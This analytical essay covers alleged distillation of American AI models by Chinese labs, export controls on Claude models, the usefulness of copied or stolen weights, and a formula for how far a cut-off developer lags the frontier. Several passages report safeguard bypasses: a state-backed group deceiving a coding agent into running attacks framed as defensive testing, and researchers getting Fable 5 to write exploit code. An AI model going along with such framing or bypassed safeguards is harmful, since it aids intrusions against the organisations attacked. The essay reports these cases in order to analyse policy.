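In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms and its ban on commercial use in China. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The companies mostly targeted coding, the use of software tools and reasoning. Anthropic says account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published.

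The figures do not justify suspecting all three equally. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1 into its own small models, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. But the figures cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service.

The US government made the same accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. The agencies described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They accused DeepSeek of distilling Claude,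 Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They also said DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for its training cost left out the cost of distilled data. They were more cautious about the state's role, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) add that the advisory contained no evidence and that the ministry had accused many American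 companies of distilling Chinese models. The advisory specifies which company targeted which model, but outsiders can't check these claims without the request records, which belong to the American companies that complain of being copied.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread in China from university experiments to ordinary industrial use. In a 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o plan the work of several AI agents so that a smaller model could learn to do the same. The researchers published this evidence themselves, so it doesn't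 depend on American accusations. It shows that the practice is common, but not how much it adds to the best Chinese models.

In the same documents, Chinese agencies encourage distillation as a way to spread AI across manufacturing, but do not tell companies to distil American models. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some of the collection could amount to theft of intellectual property. Their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official. They said they were open to acting on actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

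### Did distillation close the gap?

The US official who described the Chengdu meeting told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner told senators in April that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor. Lambert doubts that it is crucial even to post-training, or that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months.

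In July, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, estimated the American lead at six to nine months and said that it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. By that estimate, distillation may have shortened the lead by six to nine months, a little more than the four to seven months that Epoch AI's several-fold saving implies. Anthropic sells the models in question and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has reasons to prefer a high number, but the two estimates are close enough to make the claim believable.

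Even by Chhabra's figure, distillation isn't the main reason Chinese companies are close to the frontier. Without it, they would still be only a year to 18 months behind with far less compute, and something else would have to explain that. The advisory's word "core" seems too strong for the same reason. It may be accurate for a company like MiniMax, which by Anthropic's count drew over 13 million exchanges from Claude, but nobody has measured the effect across the sector. In October Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither its figures nor the government's show how much Chinese AI depends on such campaigns.

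### What happens when the teacher is out of reach

A student far behind its teacher catches up quickly through distillation, then slows as it gets close. It learns from the difference between what it would have written and what the teacher wrote, and that difference shrinks as the student improves. The Qwen model in the *PassNet* experiment started 0.27 points behind the frontier and finished 0.04 behind, so further imitation could add very little.

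A distilled model sometimes outperforms the model it learned from. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. But that takes careful selection of the best answers and further training, so the follower still depends on its own chips and staff. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

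A follower also can't distil a model it can't yet use. Anthropic used Mythos Preview privately for six weeks, which gave it a head start on every outside developer that wanted to distil it. If leaders kept each new model to themselves for six months, followers would have to wait six months to start distilling it. MiniMax's switch within a day suggests that a well-prepared follower can start collecting answers with little delay, so the start of distillation depends largely on the release date.

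In June 2026 the United States temporarily used export controls to curb foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that legal commentators called this the first time a government had enforced such controls on the use of a running model. Companies can also limit access to selected customers or close suspicious accounts, and Chhabra said Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week. They can hide a model's reasoning as well, and Lambert says that answers without the reasoning behind them are very hard to train on.

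All of these measures have drawbacks. Toner warns that tighter monitoring is likely to block legitimate customers too. The September advisory suggested that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, so any ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers. Lambert expects no leading company to stop selling API access to its models, and thinks limits on chips would achieve far more than attempts to stop distillation.

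Withholding only the newest models would also leave older ones available. Meituan's researchers were still learning from GPT-4o nearly two years after its release. Lambert reports that developers of open models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected one often works better. He also doubts that Kimi K3 was influenced by Anthropic's Fable 5, which came too late. Followers can also use freely downloadable models as teachers, and nobody can withdraw those after release.

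A developer that lost access to every outside teacher model would still have the answers it had already collected. It could train each new model on them, although they would help less as its models approached the old teacher's level. It could also pay people to write training examples. American companies already spend billions of dollars on this. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* suggests that China has enough experts to do the same, but that developers choose distillation because it is much cheaper and easier to manage.

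Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a lasting cut-off would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers most, because companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have large stores of data from their own products. Z.AI is one of those independents, and the delay to its flagship model may be an early example of such a setback. A state that can direct its largest technology companies would lose much less than a small company with few chips and no data of its own.

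## How long a copied model stays useful

Copying a model's weights, unlike distilling it, passes on all of its ability. A model that someone downloads or steals today will still do the same work in five years, on any chips with enough memory to hold it. Meanwhile, the frontier moves on and the model's knowledge goes out of date. Its owner can offset some of this by finding better ways to run it.

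### What changes around a frozen model

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a copied model that its owner doesn't improve falls another 14 points behind each year. It would take about a year and a half to fall 21 points behind, which is the gap between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o (129) and GPT-5 (150). Measured in time, its lag grows by one month every month, whatever the frontier's pace.

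Frontier progress may have sped up recently. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, above the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 159 in April, so the best public score rose about 15 points in under seven months, nearly twice the usual rate.

For many jobs, falling behind the frontier makes no difference. A model that translates documents well enough for a government office today will still do so in 2030. Falling behind matters most in software security, where defenders can use stronger models.

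An old model loses its value for hacking slowly, because repairs take time to reach users. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by working backwards from patches that had not yet reached users. Each new patch shows an attacker where a flaw was, so an old model keeps getting new targets for as long as people update late. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, attackers using AI have so far mostly exploited old weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A well-funded bank will probably be safe from a copied model long before a small organisation with old computers is.

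The model's training data also stops at a fixed date, so it may write code for outdated versions of software and lack information about recent research. The owner can paste new documents into the prompt or connect the model to a search tool, as long as those documents exist outside the frontier companies. This uses memory and computing time on every task, but the Firefox test suggests that it works, since GLM 5.3 got the information it needed from the patches.

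### Getting more out of the same weights

Someone who has the weights can keep training them for a narrow skill, as the *PassNet* researchers did with their Qwen model. A customer with remote access can do this only if the provider allows it.

The software around a model can also add abilities without changing its weights. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts that the group built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent, deceived the model into treating the attacks as defensive testing, and left it 80–90% of the tactical work. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs, which the hackers combined in a new way. They used a commercial service, but the same approach would work with a copied model. The model still invented some of its results,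 so people had to check them, and only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

Longer reasoning gives a more measurable gain. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, draw on research showing that benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of the compute spent on each answer, until the score nears its maximum:

S = a + b ln R

Here S is the score, R is the compute per answer, and a and b depend on the model and the test. Going from 10 to 100 units of compute therefore adds no more than going from one to 10. The frontier's index score has risen by a roughly constant amount each year. To keep up through longer reasoning alone, an owner would have to multiply the compute per answer by the same factor every year.

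On some tests, reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute, which is worth about eight months of frontier progress on Ho and colleagues' scale. Even if every further tenfold increase in reasoning brought another eight months, a copied model would need more than ten million times as much compute per answer to keep up for five years. Recent models already reason at length, so a copy of one includes the easiest part of this gain.

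### The falling cost of a given result

Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, based on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% on GPQA's hardest questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question. Costs fall about 75-fold a year when a result is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors match it.

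A developer with a fixed stock of chips gets only part of this saving. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fall more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year, and attribute about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms. Hardware improves about 1.5-fold a year, so the two together account for a 4.5-fold fall. The rest of the 13-fold figure probably comes from competition, investors' subsidies and differences between the studies.

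Even the threefold saving mostly requires newer models, because both studies look for the cheapest model that reaches a given score at each date. The price of running the same model falls much more slowly. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that the same model's price fell by about 10% a year. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, prices halved each year. Sellers may not lower list prices when their costs drop, so costs probably fall faster than 10% a year for an owner who runs the model and keeps improving the software, as the tripling of Kimi K3's speed for each user showed.

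Zhu also finds that the price of a completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens, which has cancelled out the lower price per token. Roodman and Bye also count the cost of whole answers, but they track only the cheapest way to reach each score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market. A cut-off developer can choose the cheapest open model, so their approach fits it better, though the 13-fold rate does not. Both results depend on benchmarks, which are fragile. When Zhu removed the tests whose questions models might have seen in training, the ranking of models barely changed, but the yearly rate of price decline changed by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6.

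Falling costs eventually bring frontier results to home computers. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on benchmarks. These are new, smaller models that match the scores of older, larger ones. Kimi K3 itself is dozens of times too large for such a card. Small models tend to know less than large ones with similar scores, so their lag in broad knowledge is probably longer than a year.

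### What a chip stock can do with a copy

A thousand H100s would need about 40 years to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's. Anyone who copies the finished weights skips that training and can use every chip for inference.

On the 32 H100s that Hyperstack used, Kimi K3's weights leave about a terabyte of memory free. That space can hold the working memory of each task in progress, a record of the text it has covered so far. If an agent, meaning an instance of the model working through a long task with software tools, needs 20 gigabytes of it, one set of weights could serve 50 agents at once, provided the chips are fast enough to keep them all busy. The table assumes that a task takes an agent one hour, or ten hours if the model reasons ten times as long.

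| Chips (H100s) | Sets of weights | Agents at once | One-hour tasks a day | Ten-hour tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 50 | 1,200 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 1,550 | 37,000 | 3,700 |
| 100,000 | 3,125 | 156,000 | 3.8 million | 380,000 |
| 4.6 million (IFP's estimate for China) | 144,000 | 7.2 million | 170 million | 17 million |

A thief with 1,000 chips would have agents as capable as those of a developer with 100,000 chips, but only a hundredth as many. For a single difficult job, such as planning one attack, 50 agents may be plenty. The number of agents matters when the work can be split into many parts, such as searching thousands of programs for flaws or running a research programme. Chips then limit progress again, because they determine how many agents can work at once. The last row is an upper bound, because China's chips belong to many owners, are already used for other work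 and in some cases have less memory than H100s.

The leaders will have far more agents than a cut-off developer. Using forecasts of high-bandwidth memory shipments to estimate how many chips factories could build, Li and Bye (2026) conclude in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* points out that a company can double its number of chips in a year, while no country can double its population in that time. A developer cut off from chip supplies cannot expand that quickly.

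A developer cut off from new chips also falls behind faster in the number of agents it can run than in raw compute. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have improved more at inference than their arithmetic speed suggests. If both rates lasted three years, a fixed stock of chips would fall 18-fold further behind in compute and nearly 100-fold in the number of agents it could run. Better software for old chips would recover some of that loss.

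### Spending compute on training or on answers

A developer can improve its results by training a better model or by letting its current model reason longer. Training takes a lot of compute once and improves every later answer, while longer reasoning takes no compute up front but adds to the compute needed for each answer.

Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses, and generating text takes about two. The compute for one training run could therefore generate about three times as many tokens as the model trained on. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the same number of operations could generate about 44 trillion. Real chips would generate fewer because they often wait for data from memory when generating text.

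Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so training compute grows with the square of model size. Ten times as much training compute therefore produces a model about 3.2 times as large, which uses 3.2 times as much compute per token. Suppose that this improves the model as much as letting it reason ten times as long, and that a task normally takes a million tokens. If one unit is the compute the original DeepSeek-V3 uses per token, training the larger model takes about 440 trillion units, and each task then takes 3.2 million. Having the original model reason longer takes 10 million units per task. Training the larger model uses less compute in total only after about 65 million tasks.

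A company with 1,000 chips would take many years to get through that many tasks, so it should use its chips for longer reasoning. A state with millions of chips could finish them within weeks, so it would gain by training a larger model. Copying lets an owner with few chips get the larger model at once, because another developer has already trained it, but each token still takes 3.2 times as much compute.

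### Released, stolen and stored weights

Most people who have a strong model's weights downloaded them after an open release. According to Epoch AI, since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or 8 points on the Capabilities Index, behind the best closed ones. At its long-run pace of 14 points a year, the frontier would take nearly seven months to gain 8 points. The frontier's recent acceleration may explain why the lag is only four months, and it also makes a four-month lag a larger gap in ability than it used to be.

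The gap is also wider than average in some skills, including hacking. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran in July 2026. One test used 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

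A thief can get a model before its release and so start at the frontier. At one gigabit a second, a file the size of Kimi K3 would take about three and a half hours to copy. *The Closing Window* points out that ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages, any of which could be stolen. Insiders could take one more easily than outsiders could. But a thief gets no help from the maker in running the model, whereas chip companies and cloud providers rushed to support Kimi K3. The thief's lead over everyone else also ends once an open model reaches the same ability, which takes about four months at the recent pace and longer for skills such as hacking.

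A developer that expects a cut-off can also store copies of models in advance. Kimi K3 fits on a single two-terabyte drive, and nobody could later verify that the developer had deleted every copy. Stored models become outdated from the day of the cut-off, but the developer can replace them with newer ones unless open releases also stop. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that they could stop, because China could restrict future models from its companies, which now lead in open releases.

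### What the June 2026 controls did to remote users

A customer who uses a model over the internet has no weights to keep. In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly such access can end. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered access to the models by any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States.

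Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, businesses that had already built the models into their work stopped in the middle of tasks and usually had no claim under their contracts. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, which must have limited the damage, and the order would have hurt far more after a year of use. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

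On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement altogether. The letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), covered exports, re-exports and sharing the models with foreigners inside the United States. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

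The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic says the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, not the model's full hacking ability, as press reports had suggested. It also says that in its tests weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a series whose earlier versions anyone can download. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the outside testers at CAISI vouched only for the strength of the safeguards, not for the comparison with weaker models. If Anthropic is right, the controls cut off its customers while developers running weaker models on their own chips could go on doing the same work.

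Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more coding requests that are harmless. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing. Other leading developers have reportedly agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Those governments can avoid that risk by running open-weight models themselves, if they accept a model some months behind the frontier.

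## Combining the rates into an estimate of the lag

A short formula can combine chip wear, the growth of the frontier's computing power and algorithmic progress into an estimate of the lag in months. The estimate is illustrative, because the formula assumes every rate is constant and researchers disagree widely about some of those rates.

### The lag formula

Assume that a model's ability depends only on its effective compute, a fair approximation for the past models that Ho and colleagues studied. The lag is then the time since the frontier had as much effective compute as the cut-off developer has now. Five numbers determine how it changes:

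- G is the factor by which the frontier's training compute grows in a year.
- S is the factor by which better algorithms raise what the frontier gets from the same compute in a year.
- K is the same yearly gain for the cut-off developer, whether it invents the methods or copies them.
- H is the factor by which new chips enlarge the developer's stock in a year. It is 1 if no chips arrive.
- w is the yearly rate at which the developer's chips fail.

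In a year the frontier multiplies its effective compute by G × S, and the developer multiplies its own by K × H × exp(−w). In logarithms, the frontier advances by ln G + ln S and the developer by ln K + ln H − w. Dividing the developer's advance by the frontier's gives the number of years the frontier needed to cover the same ground. Since a full year has passed meanwhile, the lag grows each year by

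1 − (ln K + ln H − w) / (ln G + ln S) years.

Suppose the frontier's training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, and both sides' algorithms improve threefold a year. The developer gets no new chips and loses 5% of its stock a year. In natural logs, the frontier advances by 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71 a year and the developer by 1.10 − 0.05 = 1.05. The developer therefore makes 0.39 years of frontier progress each year, so its lag grows by 0.61 years, or about 7.4 months, annually.

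After five years the developer would be about three years further behind than on the day of the cut-off, though its effective compute would have risen about 190-fold. The gap in effective compute would have widened about 4,000-fold, which is about three years of growth for a frontier that multiplies its effective compute 15-fold a year.

### Which inputs matter

The table changes the inputs to show how much each affects the result.

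| Case | G | S | K | H | Lag added each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7.4 months |
| No better algorithms reach the developer | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 12.2 months |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year for both | 5 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 5.1 months |
| The developer's stock doubles every year | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4.3 months |
| The frontier's compute grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5.8 months |
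| The frontier's algorithms improve faster than the developer's | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 8.3 months |

All six cases use a failure rate of 5%. At that rate, wear accounts for only about a week of the lag that builds up each year. At the pessimistic rate of 9%, it accounts for 12 days, and even at Titan's rate of 30% it would account for only about 40 days.

Algorithms matter much more. A developer that gets no better methods falls behind by slightly more than a year every year, because its algorithms don't improve and its chips fail. When algorithms improve tenfold for both sides, the lag grows more slowly than in the starting case, because more of the frontier's progress comes from algorithms the developer also has rather than from chips it can't buy.

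That result depends on the developer keeping pace with the frontier's methods, which is doubtful. The comparisons that hold compute roughly fixed suggest that a developer working alone gains two- to threefold a year, while Ho and colleagues' estimate for frontier models is sixfold. With S at 6 and K at 2, the lag grows by 9.7 months a year. For a fully cut-off developer that learns little from the leaders, the lag probably grows by closer to eight to ten months a year than to five.

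New chips slow the growth of the lag, but stopping it takes a lot of them. If both sides have the same algorithms, keeping the lag constant requires enough new chips to replace failures and grow the developer's stock as fast as the frontier's compute. At the starting rates, that means a little more than fivefold growth a year.

### The lag on the day of the cut-off

Most restricted developers already have less compute than the leaders. If the two sides use equally good algorithms, the lag that results from this alone is

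L₀ = ln(compute gap) / (ln G + ln S)

A tenfold gap corresponds to a lag of about 10 months if algorithms improve threefold a year, and about 7 months if they improve tenfold. The lag is shorter with faster progress because the frontier took less time to cover the same gap.

If distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of three to five, it shortens this lag by five to seven months, which would leave a developer with a tenfold compute gap only three to five months behind. The developer gradually loses that advantage after it loses access to its last good teacher model. A state that pooled scattered chips to increase the compute for its best training run tenfold would shorten its lag by 10 months.

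Catch-up time, meaning how long the developer takes to reach the frontier's present level, is longer than the lag. In the starting case the developer advances at 1.05 a year and the frontier at 2.71, so the developer needs about 2.6 months to make the progress the frontier makes in one. A developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute would reach the frontier's present level after about 26 months, by which time the frontier would be well past that level.

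### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only models that the developer trains itself. A stored copy of someone else's model starts closer to the frontier but falls behind faster. For example, an open-weight model that starts four months behind the frontier falls another 12 months behind each year if its owner doesn't improve it. The developer's own models start 10 months behind and fall another 7.4 months behind each year, so the copy stays better for about 16 months. In practice the developer would probably continue training the copy, and so do somewhat better than if it left the copy unimproved or trained only its own models.

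It also ignores how many copies of a model each side can run, and how long they can let it reason about each problem.

A more serious weakness is that K probably falls when H does. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as driven by compute spent on experiments, with each new idea harder to find than the last. In the simplest version of such a model, the yearly gain shrinks as soon as research compute stops growing. Suppose a developer's research compute had been doubling every year, enough to improve its algorithms threefold a year, and then stopped growing. Three years later, its algorithms would be improving only 1.4-fold a year. They would have improved about sixfold over the three years instead of 27-fold, and the lag would have grown by 29 months instead of 22.

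That calculation assumes the developer discovers everything itself. Copying others' methods would keep K higher, but by less if most measured algorithmic progress comes from methods that help more in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest it may.

The formula also doesn't measure how much a given lag matters in practice. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier whose spending on compute grows exponentially with a developer whose spending stays flat. It shows that the performance gap eventually shrinks to zero on any measure with an upper limit, such as the share of test questions answered correctly, because the frontier can't improve past the limit and the other developer eventually reaches it.

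On measures without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows very slowly. The gap persists, for example, in the length of task that a model can complete. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One needs a coding agent to finish tasks of a few hours correctly, and will in time hardly notice the difference between the two developers' models. The other wants the agent to take on the longest possible tasks, and will always prefer the frontier developer's model.

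A developer with flat spending can buy better hardware, which a cut-off developer can't, but the mathematics still applies as long as the cut-off developer's effective compute keeps growing. It grows if K is 3, but if K is 1 and chips are failing, it shrinks and the gap never closes on any measure that the frontier continues to improve on.

By the usual scaling rule, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. At the starting rates, the frontier would halve its errors every 20 months and the cut-off developer about every four years. The developer will eventually reach 99% reliability, which may be good enough for some jobs. But the frontier's advantage keeps growing if every further halving of errors is valuable, as it might be when an agent has to complete thousands of steps without a mistake.

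### Gan's model of a follower that learns from the leader

The lag formula treats copying as a fixed yearly gain, but a follower far behind has more to copy than one that has nearly caught up. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan includes this effect in a model of two rival countries. Gan uses the model mainly to study agreements to pause AI development, but its account of catching up does not depend on them.

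In its simplest form, the follower's monthly progress is

a + δD

where a is the speed of its own research, D is the capability gap and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops, the gap narrows and diffusion slows with it, until only the follower's own research is left to cover the last stretch. The follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ months, with u = δD / a

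Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace with the leader until then, its lag was D / (a + δD) months, and T is always longer than that. The difference between T and this lag grows with the follower's reliance on diffusion.

In Gan's example, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The lag and the catch-up time are both inputs, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts. Gan then calculated how much diffusion would be needed for both to be true. The result is sensitive to the lag. In the simple version of the model, with the catch-up time fixed at 12 months, diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress if it starts four months behind and 58% if it starts eight months behind.

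Gan also assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, that research speed grows with the square root of the compute devoted to it, and that better models make further research faster. The scenario starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, not as estimates of any country's capabilities.

The compute gap implied by the calibration looks too large for China. The follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed at the same level of capability, which corresponds to having 1.7% of the leader's compute. That is a gap of nearly 60-fold, while Rhodium Group's estimates of the gap between the United States and China range from threefold to 17-fold. With a tenfold gap, the square-root rule gives a research speed of 32% of the leader's. In Gan's alternative cases, the catch-up time for a follower starting six months behind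 is 9.1 months at 27% of the leader's speed and 7.6 months at 42%. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months.

For a small company, a 60-fold gap is more realistic. The table shows how long Gan's main follower would take to catch up with a leader that has stopped advancing if controls slowed the follower in different ways. Gan reports the first four cases, and the last three come from solving the same equation with one or both sources of progress changed.

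| Change to the follower | Months to reach the stopped leader |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 |
| Its own research a quarter slower | 13.5 |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 |
| No growth in its research capacity | 15 |
| No diffusion | 20 |
| No growth and no diffusion | 39 |

Freezing the chip stock or stopping diffusion alone has a moderate effect while the other source of progress continues. Doing both more than triples the catch-up time. The 15 months for a frozen stock is close to what the lag formula gives for a six-month lag, but the agreement is partly luck because Gan chose 12 months as an input.

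The two models differ much more if the leader keeps advancing. In Gan's, if the leader moves at a steady speed v, the gap settles at (v − a) / δ, because a wider gap brings more diffusion. The follower's lag can then never exceed 1/δ, which is about nine and a half months at Gan's diffusion rate of 10.6% a month. In the lag formula, the developer falls another 7.4 months behind every year.

The disagreement comes from the diffusion term, which does not depend on the follower's compute, so a follower with almost no chips would still close a tenth of the gap each month. That is hard to believe for a cut-off developer, which needs its own training compute to use a leader's methods or answers. Gan's version is more plausible over a year or two for a follower that still gets some new chips. For a frozen chip stock over five years, the lag formula is the better guide.

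### When AI speeds up AI research

Both models so far either explain the leader's pace only by better methods and more chips, or assume how AI will change it. There is now some evidence about AI's effect. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, placed staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

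The published evidence is mainly an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, and attributes perhaps 80% of the present speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

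A lag measured in months hides this kind of change. Suppose a follower is six months behind a frontier that gains 14 points a year on the index, a gap of 7 points. If the frontier's pace doubles, the follower can keep its lag at six months only by doubling its own pace half a year later, and the gap still grows to 14 points. If the follower keeps its old pace, then a year after the frontier speeds up, its lag has grown to only nine months, but the gap has tripled to 21 points, the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

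A speed-up at the frontier may not affect a cut-off developer's lag for a long time. Suppose the developer has a tenth of the frontier's compute and the starting rates above, and the frontier's rate of progress doubles on the day of the cut-off through algorithms the developer never obtains. Two years later the developer's lag is 25 months, the same as without the speed-up, because it is still passing through levels the frontier reached before the cut-off. But the gap in effective compute is about 60,000-fold instead of 280-fold. On Ho and colleagues' scale, that is 1.9 units instead of 0.9. For comparison, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were 0.56 units apart.

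Public releases can also hide a change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

### Would a follower speed up too?

That depends on what caused the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that AI assistance may not explain it either. The frontier's score on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed a similar acceleration only in late 2025. On this reading,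 Anthropic's acceleration came from reasoning models, as OpenAI's had earlier.

Other measurements give this some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures had sped up since 2023, with reasoning models on a trend two to three times as steep as other models. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from every developer. That lower figure is arguably the right one for estimating a lag, because the frontier means the best model from any company. At that rate, a six-month lag would equal about 10 points.

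Several companies copied reasoning models within months, so if reasoning explains Anthropic's speed-up, followers can get most of it. Help from AI agents is harder to copy because it requires strong models and many chips to run them. Epoch AI expects this help to widen the capability gap between companies with a lot of compute and those with little, even if the compute gap stays the same.

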